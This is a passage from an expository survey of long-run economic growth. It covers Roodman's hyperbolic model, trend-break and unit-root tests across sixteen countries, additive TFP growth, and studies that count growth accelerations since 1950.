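The same feedback can work through output instead of population. Roodman gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Suppose investment adds one unit to each, doubling all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy.

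To fit the idea to history, Roodman uses an equation with random shocks:

$$dY=(sY^{1+B}+\delta Y)\,dt+\sigma\sqrt{Y\cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

The first term represents output that people reinvest, and $\delta$ is a constant rate of loss or gain. The last term adds random shocks, where $dW$ is a random step and $\sigma$ sets its size. Dividing by $Y$ gives a growth rate of $sY^B+\delta$ plus noise. The average growth rate is constant when $B=0$ and rises in proportion to output when $B=1$, like Kremer's population. Without shocks, output reaches infinity at a finite date if $B$ is above zero and reinvestment exceeds losses at the start.

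In this model, a shock that lowers output, such as a plague, also lowers later growth, because growth depends on the level of output. Kremer's regression does not carry shocks forward in this way within a period. Roodman substitutes $X=Y^{-B}$, which turns the equation into a process with a known probability distribution. He can then calculate how likely each output figure is given the previous one, whether the gap is 5,000 years or nine, and choose the values of the four parameters that make the whole series most likely.

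The preferred series has 36 data points from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It gives an estimate of $B=0.55$, with a standard error of 0.05, which is strong evidence against constant exponential growth. At that value, the growth rate doubles whenever output rises by a factor of $2^{1/0.55}$, or about 3.5. Under the formula without shocks, growth would rise from 3.5 to 7 percent a year in about 26 years. Such a doubling would start a new mode on Hanson's account but continue the old pattern on Roodman's.

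Actual world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. This is a weak test because the band is very wide. At the best-fitting parameters, half of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE reach infinite output by 1527.

Roodman ran a better test by fitting the model only to earlier data and then checking the next figure against its prediction. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the data up to 1700 predicted. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data up to 1820 and 1870, respectively. If the model were right, three such high results in a row would occur somewhere among the fourteen dates tested only about 1 percent of the time. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The four latest figures, from 1990 to 2019, were all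 low compared with the model's predictions.

The fitted value of $B$ also shows how much growth should have risen as the economy expanded. In the next table, each period's output is the geometric mean of output in its first and last years.

| Change between periods | Rise in growth predicted from output | Actual rise in growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 to 1700–1820 | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1700–1820 to 1820–1913 | 1.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
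| 1820–1913 to 1913–1970 | 2.2-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1913–1970 to 1970–2019 | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold |

Over the whole span, the rule predicts a 12-fold rise, fairly close to the actual 18-fold rise. But it predicts too little acceleration around the Industrial Revolution and too much since 1970. Even under this rule, then, a doubling of growth can be a regime change if it comes well before output has risen 3.5-fold.

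Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. If the model is correct, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in $10^{69}$. With data ending in 2000, the median was 2031, so 19 more years of data moved the date 16 years later. The parameters also imply growth of about 7 percent a year at 2019's output, twice the actual rate. Roodman doesn't take the prediction of infinite output literally. In one simulation with natural resources that run down as the economy grows, output collapses instead, and he reads the results as a sign that the long-run path is unstable.

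### How much the early figures can show

All three models depend on ancient figures that are largely guesses. Most of the population estimates come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that Angus Maddison, whose estimates are the main source for historical output, also relied heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500.

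Income figures are even scarcer. De Long estimated ancient incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Roodman rejects that method because the relationship comes from a time when people were escaping Malthusian conditions. He assumes an income of $400 a person in 10,000 BCE, takes Maddison's figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and lets income rise and fall with population in between. As a result, world income per person in his series falls slightly during the century of the Black Death, although survivors in Europe probably became richer, as they did in England. For most dates before 1500, the output series therefore adds no evidence beyond the population figures.

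Whether growth doubled can depend on the output estimate for a single year. In Roodman's series, growth averaged 0.039 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.083 percent from then until 1500. He weights the data using an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75 percent for the year 1, from a database built for climate research. If output in that year was 75 percent higher than his estimate, the two averages become 0.045 and 0.046 percent, and the doubling disappears. The speed-up that remains before 1500 comes mainly after 5000 BCE, which fits Hanson's farming mode.

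Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the data cannot rule out separate jumps with steadier growth between them. Using population data up to 1700, he estimated that the exponent equivalent to $B$ was between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes both zero, which would mean exponential growth, and values high enough to produce hyperbolic growth, so the regression has little power to distinguish the two.

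In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the claim that growth had accelerated. If output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than anyone estimates. Christiano conceded that if output only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same calculation would give a rise of about 100-fold, which is much more plausible. His argument therefore depends on the same uncertain figure for the year 1.

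Roodman tested for errors by lowering all the figures, with the largest cuts for the oldest, and then raising them in the same way. The estimate of $B$ ranged only from 0.49 to 0.62, and the median date from 2050 to 2043. But this test shifts the figures for neighbouring dates together, so it doesn't test for a large error at a single date. Including annual data after 1950 has a larger effect, lowering $B$ to 0.43 and moving the median date to 2073. The fit also depends heavily on the 12 observations dated 1820 or later, because they include every growth rate above 0.6 percent.

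Garfinkel and Roodman disagree less than one would expect from their models. In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. He argues that this would not make another acceleration unlikely, since extrapolating Hanson's jumps also leads to extreme growth.

### Steady growth since 1960

Figures for recent decades are much more reliable, and they are evidence against continued acceleration. World growth in Roodman's series was 4.9 percent a year in the 1960s and between 3.0 and 3.8 percent in each decade since. Output rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019, which by his estimate of $B$ should have more than tripled the growth rate. Roodman suggests that the slowdown could be permanent or a pause of about a century.

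Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, replies that one theory can explain both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. When richer families began to have fewer children, more output no longer meant more workers, and this feedback weakened. If that is right, the pattern that held for thousands of years no longer applies, at least until something such as AI can replace the missing workers. A doubling of world growth today would then be a regime change compared with the past 60 years, even if it restored the older pattern.

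More recent work questions whether even steady exponential growth is the right baseline. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, its growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent by the time it reaches 200. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These results concern TFP in individual countries, so they don't directly contradict models of world output, which also grows with population and capital. But if TFP growth is additive, its growth rate falls unless the yearly gains keep getting larger, and a doubling of that rate would require a jump in the gains like the three Philippon identifies.

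## Twentieth-century growth in the United States and fifteen other countries

Electric power, the car and the computer all spread through the American economy between 1880 and 1987. If such technologies move an economy to a faster trend, American growth should have sped up over that period. Jones (1995) looked for this change in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* by imagining an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of GDP per person for 1880 to 1929 and extends it to 1987.

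The line overshoots the actual 1987 level by only about 5 percent. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987. Leaving out the Depression and the war raises the later figure only to 1.91 percent. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) uses newer data and gives 1.75 percent for 1870–1929 and 1.95 percent for 1950–1994. If growth had doubled in 1950 and stayed at the higher rate, Americans in 1987 would have been almost twice as rich as the old trend implied.

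The formal tests are much less decisive. Jones's 95 percent interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points, wide enough to include a doubling. When he searched for the most likely date of a single change, he got 1933, the bottom of the Depression. Growth was 1.6 percentage points faster afterwards, but even that increase is far from statistically significant.

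Although the line fits so well, the interval is wide because it treats each year's growth as independent, which means a bad year lowers output permanently. Its width implies yearly noise of about 4 percentage points. With permanent shocks of that size, a forecast made in 1929 for 1987 would typically miss by more than 40 percent and would come within 5 percent less than one time in ten. Either the imaginary economist was lucky, or shocks to American output fade and the economy returns to its line.

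### What a steady growth rate can hide

Jones tested theories in which a lasting rise in investment, schooling or research permanently raises the growth rate. The average American adult had 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986, and the number of scientists and engineers in research grew exponentially. Since growth did not rise, he concludes that these changes had no large lasting effect on growth, unless other changes cancelled them out, which he thinks would be an astonishing coincidence.

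This is less far-fetched for technologies, because their contribution to growth can run out. Jones estimates that a permanent rise in investment speeds up growth for only eight to ten years, after which output is higher but grows at its old rate. If electrification similarly added 0.8 percentage points to growth for 30 years, output would end up 27 percent higher. Growth would then drop from 1.8 to 1.0 percent unless cars or something else replaced its contribution. If each technology arrived as the last one faded, a chart of GDP per person would show a straight line, even though each had mattered a great deal.

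Steady progress in computer chips, for example, took ever more effort. Philippon cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years may now take 18 times the research resources it took in the 1970s. The straight line is therefore reasonable evidence that no technology lifted American growth far above its old rate for long, but it cannot show how fast the economy would have grown without new technologies.

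### Testing for a unit root when the trend may bend

Whether American output really returns to a line is a question for a unit-root test. The usual one, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, estimates

$$\Delta y_t=\mu+\beta t+\alpha y_{t-1}+\sum_j c_j\,\Delta y_{t-j}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of output and $\Delta$ means the change from the year before. If $\alpha=-0.3$ and the lagged changes are zero, 30 percent of any gap between output and its trend line closes within a year. If $\alpha=0$, nothing pulls output back, and the series has a unit root. The test rejects a unit root when the estimate of $\alpha$ is far enough below zero.

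In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser applied this kind of test to 14 long American series and could not reject a unit root in 13 of them, according to *Restricted Structural Change and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Papell and Prodan, 2006). Pierre Perron objected in 1989 that a trend with a single drop or bend in it would produce the same result. Output would stay on one side of the fitted straight line for decades, and the test would wrongly indicate a series without a trend line. Once he allowed for a drop after the 1929 crash or a change of slope after the 1973 oil shock, most of the series returned to trend.

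Perron had picked those dates with hindsight. In 1992 Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews tried every possible year, kept the one that gave the strongest evidence against a unit root, and raised the threshold for rejection to allow for the search. At the 5 percent level, the test statistic must reach 5.08 if both the level and the slope of the trend may change, compared with about 3.4 in the ordinary test. They rejected a unit root for fewer series than Perron did, but still rejected it for American output.

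Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, applied this test to 16 countries, using up to 130 years of data ending in 1989. Their equation has two extra terms:

$$\Delta y_t=\mu+\theta\,DU_t+\beta t+\gamma\,DT_t+\alpha y_{t-1}+\sum_j c_j\,\Delta y_{t-j}+\varepsilon_t$$

$DU_t$ equals 1 after the break and 0 before it, so $\theta$ measures a change in level. $DT_t$ equals $t$ after the break and 0 before it, so $\gamma$ measures a change in slope. If output settles into steady growth at rate $g$, the terms that rise with time must cancel out, so $\beta+\alpha g=0$ and

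$$g_{\text{before}}=-\frac{\beta}{\alpha},\qquad g_{\text{after}}=-\frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha}$$

For Japanese GDP per person, the estimates are $\beta=0.0102$, $\gamma=0.0215$ and $\alpha=-0.53$. The implied steady growth rate is 1.9 percent a year before the break and 6.0 percent after it.

Ben-David and Papell tested total GDP and GDP per person for each country, which makes 32 series. When they allowed for no break in the trend, they could reject a unit root at the 10 percent level in only two series, both American. When they allowed for one break, they could reject it in 20. The case for an unbroken straight line is therefore strongest for the US.

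A rejection does not establish that a series follows a bent trend, because the hypothesis under test is a unit root with no break, and a series with both a unit root and a break may also lead to rejection. The search also picks the year in which a break counts most against the unit root, which may not be the year in which growth changed most. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*, suggest treating the single break as a metaphor for a few large events that set the path of output for a decade or two.

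### Growth before and after the break

The table shows Ben-David and Papell's results for growth in GDP per person, in percent a year. The last column is average growth after a country returned to its pre-break path.

| Country | Break | Before | After | After regaining the old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1944 | 0.78 | 4.37 | 3.80 |
| Belgium | 1939 | 0.85 | 3.18 | 2.84 |
| Denmark | 1939 | 1.57 | 2.83 | 2.56 |
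| France | 1939 | 1.18 | 3.73 | 3.14 |
| Germany | 1955 | 1.67 | 2.46 | – |
| Italy | 1939 | 1.42 | 4.26 | 3.76 |
| Japan | 1944 | 1.92 | 5.98 | 5.64 |
| Netherlands | 1939 | 1.48 | 3.10 | 2.37 |
| Norway | 1939 | 1.74 | 3.58 | 3.41 |
| Switzerland | 1944 | 1.53 | 1.53 | – |
| Finland | 1913 | 1.74 | 3.26 | 3.06 |
| Sweden | 1916 | 1.52 | 2.94 | 2.66 |
| United Kingdom | 1918 | 1.07 | 1.93 | 1.73 |
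| Australia | 1927 | 0.52 | 2.10 | 2.07 |
| Canada | 1928 | 2.17 | 2.74 | 2.34 |
| United States | 1929 | 1.67 | 2.09 | 1.90 |

The median country doubled its growth rate, and the average rate rose from 1.43 to 3.13 percent. The changes ranged from none in Switzerland to a more than fivefold rise in Austria. The rates for Australia, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland are less reliable because the test could not reject a unit root for those countries.

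None of the dates points to a particular invention. Ben-David and Papell attribute 13 of the 16 breaks to the world wars, although Germany's came ten years after the Second World War ended. The other three came just before the Depression or at its start. In 14 countries, output dropped sharply at the break and then grew faster than before. A technology may still have driven the faster growth, but if so, the wars and the Depression determined when that growth began.

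### Recovery and catch-up

Robert Solow's standard growth model predicts a burst of growth after a war. War destroys machines and buildings, but many of the workers who used them survive, so new investment is unusually productive. Growth should stay high until the country has rebuilt its capital, then return to its old rate.

Jones linked the postwar jumps in his data to war damage. In all 14 other countries he examined, average growth was higher in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929. The increase was statistically significant in six, and war had severely damaged all of those except Australia. Growth then declined between 1950 and 1988 in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Japan had the largest decline, at 1.8 percentage points a decade.

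Ben-David and Papell tested the recovery explanation by extending each country's old path past the break. France was back on its path by 1949, Austria by 1950 and Denmark by 1958. If the fast growth had been only a recovery, it should have ended about then. Instead, from then on, growth averaged 2.95 percent in the 14 countries, about twice the 1.43 percent of the old paths. Only Canada and the United States returned to roughly their earlier rates.

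But the old paths may have been too easy to regain. For countries with a break in the Second World War, the model fits one line to all the years from 1870 up to the break, including the First World War and the Depression, which probably makes the line flatter. Austria's line rises by only 0.78 percent a year, so Austrians could pass it in 1950 and still be poorer than they would have been without the two wars.

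Catch-up with the United States could also have kept growth high long after a country had rebuilt. Europe and Japan could keep adopting machines and methods that American firms already used until the gap closed. Suppose a country starts with half the American income per person and grows by 3.0 percent a year while the US grows by 1.9 percent. Closing the gap takes 63 years. A catch-up that began in the late 1940s could therefore last beyond 2000, more than a decade after Ben-David and Papell's data end in 1989.

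Ben-David and Papell favour a different explanation, from the economist Mancur Olson. In a long-stable society, interest groups accumulate and block changes that would hurt their members. A war or collapse breaks the groups' power, and labour and capital can then move to better uses. In support, they find that countries whose income fell furthest at the break later had the largest increases in growth. Even after countries had regained their old paths, the size of the fall accounts for about a third of the variation in how much growth in GDP per person increased. But catch-up predicts the same pattern, because a country whose income fell further was also left further behind the United States.

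### Allowing a second break

A model with one break cannot show both the postwar boom and its end. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell therefore tried every pair of break dates, with still stricter thresholds, in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth* (2001). The growth rates below are for GDP per person, again in percent a year.

| Country | Breaks | Before the first | Between | After the second | Last ÷ first |
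|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1929, 1955 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| Germany | 1944, 1958 | 1.83 | 6.81 | 2.76 | 1.51 |
| Austria | 1944, 1959 | 1.09 | 8.73 | 3.11 | 2.86 |
| Sweden | 1916, 1963 | 1.27 | 2.93 | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 1942, 1966 | 1.03 | 4.15 | 2.84 | 2.76 |
| Japan | 1944, 1973 | 1.69 | 7.68 | 3.29 | 1.95 |
| Netherlands | 1939, 1975 | 1.09 | 2.87 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
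| Denmark | 1939, 1975 | 1.53 | 2.70 | 1.53 | 1.01 |
| France | 1939, 1974 | 1.29 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| Belgium | 1916, 1939 | 0.90 | 1.63 | 2.62 | 2.90 |
| Norway | 1917, 1939 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Finland | 1916, 1943 | 1.11 | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.05 |
| Switzerland | 1921, 1944 | 0.98 | 1.21 | 2.27 | 2.31 |
| United Kingdom | 1918, 1945 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 2.13 | 1.90 |
| Australia | 1891, 1927 | 1.31 | 0.65 | 1.87 | 1.43 |
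| Canada | 1908, 1928 | 1.98 | 1.76 | 2.35 | 1.19 |

The first nine countries all slowed after the second break. Only four of those slowdowns began between 1973 and 1975, so the first oil shock cannot explain most of them. Six countries ended with a growth rate more than twice their original one, and Japan and the United Kingdom came close.

Evidence that a trend has shifted is little help in predicting how long the new rate will last. Growth in the Netherlands more than doubled in 1939 and stayed high on average for 36 years, then returned to exactly its old rate. In the worked example at the start, 15 years of data were enough to detect a doubling even with serial correlation. A Dutch economist in 1970 would have had twice as many years of data and could reasonably have concluded that the trend had changed, but the fast growth ended five years later.

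Some of the break dates change with the model's specification. The second American break in total GDP falls in 1978, 1942 or 1955, depending on how many changes of slope the model allows. Ben-David and colleagues know of no accepted method for choosing between these versions, and call their choice subjective. They also concede that nobody can distinguish a permanently faster trend from a very long transition to a higher level of output with a model that uses only a country's output. Their results therefore do not rule out catch-up, which is such a transition.

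*Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth* (Papell and Prodan, 2014) uses more than 139 years of data to test whether each country's GDP per person followed one unchanged trend, shifted in level or changed its growth rate.

| Description | Countries it fits |
|---|---|
| One unchanged trend | United States, Canada |
| Level shift | Three other OECD countries |
| Growth shift | Seven OECD countries and four Asian countries |

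Papell and Prodan report that transitions do not drive these results, which is evidence against explaining them as a simple postwar recovery. The United States is again unusual, and Ben-David and colleagues warn against judging theories of growth mainly by its record. But it was one of the few countries that could not speed up its growth by copying a richer one, so its record is the better guide to what new technology does at the frontier.

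### Growth by constant amounts

Every test so far assumes that steady growth means a constant percentage. Philippon's finding that TFP rises by constant amounts changes that baseline. The expected path of TFP, $A$, over the next $\tau$ years is

$$\text{exponential: } A_{t+\tau}=A_t(1+g)^{\tau}\qquad\qquad \text{additive: } A_{t+\tau}=A_t+b\tau$$

In a test much like Jones's, he fitted the exponential and additive models to American TFP for 1947–1983 and used them to predict TFP for 1984–2019. Both fit the first period about equally well, but in the second the exponential forecast was much too high and the additive one was roughly right. He then made rolling ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890, and the additive model had smaller errors in every country.

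If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, American TFP rises by about 0.0245 a year. That is growth of 2.45 percent in 1947 but only 0.9 percent in 2019, when TFP had reached about 2.8. On Philippon's account the trend stayed the same throughout, though an economist who expects a constant percentage would see a severe slowdown.

The additive baseline also changes what counts as a doubling. If American TFP growth rose to 1.8 percent, it would be about a quarter higher than its postwar average of 1.45 percent, but double an additive trend of 0.9 percent. The yearly gain would have to rise from 0.0245 to about 0.05.

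Philippon finds one break in the American data since 1890. He dates it to 1933 but thinks it could lie anywhere from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War. With TFP now set to 1 in 1890, the yearly gain rises from 0.017 to 0.057 at the break. TFP was about 1.75 by then, so growth jumped from 1.0 to 3.3 percent a year. He attributes the increase to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which firms began using on a large scale decades after their invention.

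When Jones looked for a change in the growth of GDP per person, the best candidate was also 1933, but the change was not significant. Averages over long periods hide most of the jump that Philippon describes. TFP grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 1890 to 1933 and by 1.45 percent a year after 1947. The two rates are close because, under additive growth, the percentage rate starts falling as soon as the jump is over.

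The two models also imply different values for an early invention. Philippon asks what would have happened if the TFP boom of the 1930s had come 20 years sooner. American TFP would now be 58 percent higher under exponential growth, because everything since would have built on the larger base, and 10 percent higher under additive growth. He considers the 58 percent figure implausible. To cover the record since 1600, he combines the models. Yearly gains are constant within each era, and each year there is a 0.5 to 1 percent chance that a new technology starts another era with a different yearly gain.

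Callum Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, calculate how long it takes to tell the models apart. After $t$ years the two paths differ by roughly $(gt)^2/2$. With growth of 2 percent and measurement noise of 1 percent, the difference reaches twice the noise after about ten years. This assumes the growth rate is known. In practice, they find the American data inconclusive until about 1960, because early growth was slow and the break in the 1930s looks like the upward curve of exponential growth.

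One objection is that the additive model may perform better partly because of how it treats noise. The standard deviation of American TFP growth was 4.9 percent before the Second World War and 1.5 percent after it. The swings hardly changed in absolute terms, so a model with shocks of constant absolute size has an advantage whatever the trend. Jones and colleagues respond that the additive model's mean squared error is still less than half that of the exponential model when only the central forecasts are compared. They accept that they could not reject a model that curves upward less than the exponential one. The evidence against growth at a constant percentage rate is therefore stronger than the evidence for growth by exactly constant amounts.

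The result also depends on what counts as TFP. Philippon includes the effect of a better-educated workforce. Without it, the yearly gains drift downwards, though not significantly. Removing education and rescaling TFP to measure the efficiency of labour gives a line just as straight. But this version implies that yearly gains in output per hour will level off if schooling stops improving, whereas in his preferred version they keep getting larger.

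The evidence is less uniform abroad than in the United States. Ireland is an exception among the 23 countries in the later paper, and China's record is ambiguous because its TFP started rising only around 1980 and sped up between 2000 and 2010. In the 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research version, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe the international series as consistent with additive growth.

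The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, suggests that computers have not yet produced a break in growth but may still do so, since the break from electrification did not appear until the 1930s.

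## Sudden growth accelerations across countries since 1950

The long records of 16 mostly rich countries contain too few changes of trend to show how often growth doubles or how long a doubling lasts. Comparable figures for GDP per person since the 1950s cover more than a hundred countries. Each country's record is short, but together they contain dozens of sudden accelerations, which economists can count and follow.

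### What counts as an acceleration

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, set rules that later studies either adopted or tried to improve. For each year $t$, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of GDP per person from $t$ to $t+7$ and use its slope as the growth rate. An acceleration starts in year $t$ if

$$g_{t,t+7}\ge 3.5,\qquad g_{t,t+7}-g_{t-7,t}\ge 2.0,\qquad y_{t+7}\ge \max_{i\le t}\,y_i$$

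where $g$ is growth in percent a year and $y$ is GDP per person. Growth must therefore reach at least 3.5 percent over eight years of data and be at least 2 percentage points faster than before. The third condition excludes pure recoveries, because income must end above its earlier peak. When several neighbouring years qualify, the authors choose the one where a bend in the trend fits the data best.

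Indonesia's 1967 acceleration qualified easily. Annual growth in GDP per person rose from -0.8 to 5.5 percent, an increase of 6.3 points, and stayed rapid in the following decade. A second acceleration, in 1987, only just qualified. Growth rose from 3.4 to 5.5 percent, but income fell in the following years, which included the Asian financial crisis.

These rules do not test for a doubling. A rise from 1.5 to 3 percent fails both growth conditions, while Japan's rise from 5.8 to 9.0 percent in 1958 passes despite being far short of a doubling. Hausmann and colleagues list growth rates for 81 episodes. Growth at least doubled from a positive rate in 50 of them and rose but less than doubled in 10. The other 21 began when income was falling.

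### How often growth accelerated and how often it lasted

Hausmann and colleagues found 83 accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992, in 60 of the 110 countries they examined. The median acceleration raised growth by 4 percentage points. An acceleration could have begun in any of 3,097 country-years, which gives a rate of 2.7 percent a year, or about a 25 percent chance per decade. The rate fell from 8.4 percent a year in the late 1950s to 1.6 percent in the 1980s, so a base rate from one period may not suit another.

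Of the 69 episodes that could be followed into the next decade, growth stayed at 2 percent or more in 37, slowed to between 0 and 2 percent in 16, and turned negative in 16. If the other episodes are similar, a country has about a 13 percent chance per decade of starting an acceleration that lasts. However, 2 percent is a lenient threshold for lasting. Pakistan's growth rose from 1.4 to 4.6 percent in 1979 and fell to 2.3 percent in the 1990s, so the episode counts as sustained even though most of the gain had disappeared.

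Some of the 83 episodes may have been ordinary fluctuations. Suppose trend growth is a constant 2 percent and yearly growth varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, as it does in many poor countries. Then at any given date, growth over the next seven years has roughly a 1 in 8 chance of averaging at least 3.5 percent and beating the previous seven years' average by at least 2 points. Neighbouring dates tend to qualify together, so these odds don't directly give the number of episodes to expect, but a volatile country could easily meet both conditions at some point in 36 years. Hausmann and colleagues report that almost all their episodes are statistically significant, but they chose the starting dates for the best fit, which makes the usual significance thresholds too lenient.

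Errors in the GDP figures are a further problem. Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, looked for the same episodes in two newer datasets and confirmed only 45 of the 83, even allowing starting dates to differ by two years. Only 12 of the original 37 sustained accelerations were confirmed. Haiti's growth from 1990 was 12.7 percent a year in the original data, but −1.2 percent in one newer dataset and −4.5 percent in the other.

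### Few accelerations had the expected causes

Hausmann and colleagues tested three possible causes: economic liberalisation, a change of political regime, and an external shock (a large rise in export prices relative to import prices).

| Event | Accelerations that came with or soon after it (%) | Events that came with or soon before an acceleration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic liberalisation | 14.5 | 18.2 |
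| Political regime change | 50.6 | 13.6 |
| External shock | 27.5 | 5.1 |

The figure for political regime change is probably too high. Xu found that the original data counted even a one-point change in a country's democracy score, although the stated rule required three points.

Knowing about events such as external shocks and liberalisation hardly helps to predict an acceleration. The study's main model gave an average probability of 10 percent for the accelerations that occurred, compared with 6.6 percent across all cases. External shocks mostly preceded accelerations that faded. Liberalisation made sustained accelerations more likely, but only 9 percent of liberalisations came with or before one. The study did not test new technology as a cause, so these results do not show how often it starts an acceleration.

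### Finding breaks with a statistical test

Jones and Olken (2007), in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, set no minimum size for a change in growth. They assume that yearly growth varies around a constant average within each regime:

$$g_t=a_R+e_t$$

Here $a_R$ is average growth in regime $R$ and $e_t$ is noise. The search for break dates works much like the earlier search for two breaks, except that the number of breaks is not fixed in advance. The test adds another break only if it improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

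With this method, Jones and Olken found 73 breaks in 48 of 125 countries, 30 upward and 43 downward. In their simulations, the test wrongly found a break in about 11 percent of series without one. At that rate, about 14 countries would have shown a break by chance if no country's trend had changed, so 48 is strong evidence that trends shift.

The test misses many smaller changes. In simulations with 40 years of data, it detected 91 percent of breaks equal to two standard deviations of yearly noise, but only 24 percent of breaks equal to half a standard deviation. Average growth rose by 6.8 percentage points at the upward breaks it found. A rise in growth from 1.5 to 3 percent in an economy as noisy as the postwar United States is only about 0.6 standard deviations, so the test would probably miss it.

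The 30 upward breaks come from about 5,500 country-years, which implies that a country has about a 5 percent chance of an upward break in a given decade. This is a fifth of the rate that Hausmann and colleagues found.

### Adding a minimum size to the search

Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, in *Looking for a Break*, combine the two approaches. They use the same kind of search to find the best candidate dates, at least eight years apart, but judge each candidate by the size of the change in growth instead of its statistical significance. The first change in a country's record must exceed 2 points. After that, a change must be at least 3 points if it goes in the opposite direction to the previous one, but only 1 point if it goes in the same direction. They set the lower threshold because they expect a country already growing fast to find it harder to speed up again by as much.

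Brazil has four candidate dates:

| Date | Growth before (%) | Growth after (%) | Change needed (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2 | Accepted |
| 1980 | 6.3 | −1.1 | 3 | Accepted |
| 1992 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 3 | Rejected |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1 | Accepted |

Brazil's 2002 break depends on 1992 counting as the previous acceleration even though it was rejected as a break. This lowers the threshold for 2002 to 1 point. Brazilian growth averaged about zero from 1980 to 2002. Measured against that average, the rise in 2002 was 2.5 points and would have failed the 3-point threshold.

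With these rules, Kar and colleagues find 156 upward and 158 downward breaks in 125 countries between 1950 and 2010. The purely statistical test finds only 59 upward breaks in the same data, so most of the difference comes from the method. Their approach finds breaks in volatile countries that the statistical test misses, but it excludes smaller changes in steady ones. For example, they reject a Canadian slowdown of about 1 percentage point in 1979 that the test detects. They would also reject a first rise in growth from 1.5 to 3 percent, however long it lasted.

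### How much the count depends on the method

Counts based on fixed thresholds also depend on the cutoff and the period over which growth is measured. Hausmann and colleagues find 125 accelerations instead of 83 if they measure growth over five years, and 37 if they use ten. Lowering the required rise in growth from 2 to 1.5 percentage points gives 93 episodes, and raising it to 2.5 gives 67.

Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues (2024), in *A New Approach for Identifying Growth Accelerations*, set a separate threshold for each country, halfway between the mean and the standard deviation of its growth rate. An acceleration must last at least eight years, with allowance for brief dips, and end with income above its earlier peak. They find 134 accelerations, which lasted 13.4 years on average. But in a steady economy the threshold can be lower than the country's own average growth. If growth averages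 3 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, the threshold is 2.5 percent. A long acceleration on this measure is therefore not always a departure from the country's normal growth.

India shows how far the methods disagree:

| Study | Countries | Data or starting dates | Upward shifts | Indian accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausmann and colleagues | 110 | Starts in 1957–1992 | 83 | 1982 |
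| Jones and Olken | 125 | Data from 1950 to 2000 | 30 | None |
| Kar and colleagues | 125 | Data from 1950 to 2010 | 156 | 1993 and 2002 |
| Gootjes and colleagues | 181 | Data from 1951 to 2023 | 134 | 2003 |

When Gootjes and colleagues applied the 2004 rules to newer data, they found no growth acceleration in India, because growth never rose by 2 percentage points over eight years. Yet India became one of the world's largest economies during this time. Its growth increased in several modest steps, which rules designed for sudden jumps tend to miss.

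### Growth in one decade is a poor guide to the next

Another approach, which doesn't require dating breaks, is to test whether countries that grow fast in one decade also grow fast in the next. Pritchett and Summers (2013) calculated this correlation for up to 142 countries in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*. A correlation of 1 would mean that differences in growth between countries persisted completely, and 0 that they did not persist at all. The correlation between consecutive decades was 0.34 to 0.36 from the 1950s to the 1990s, and 0.24 between the 1990s and the 2000s. Growth in one decade thus explains only 6 to 13 percent of the variation between countries in the next.

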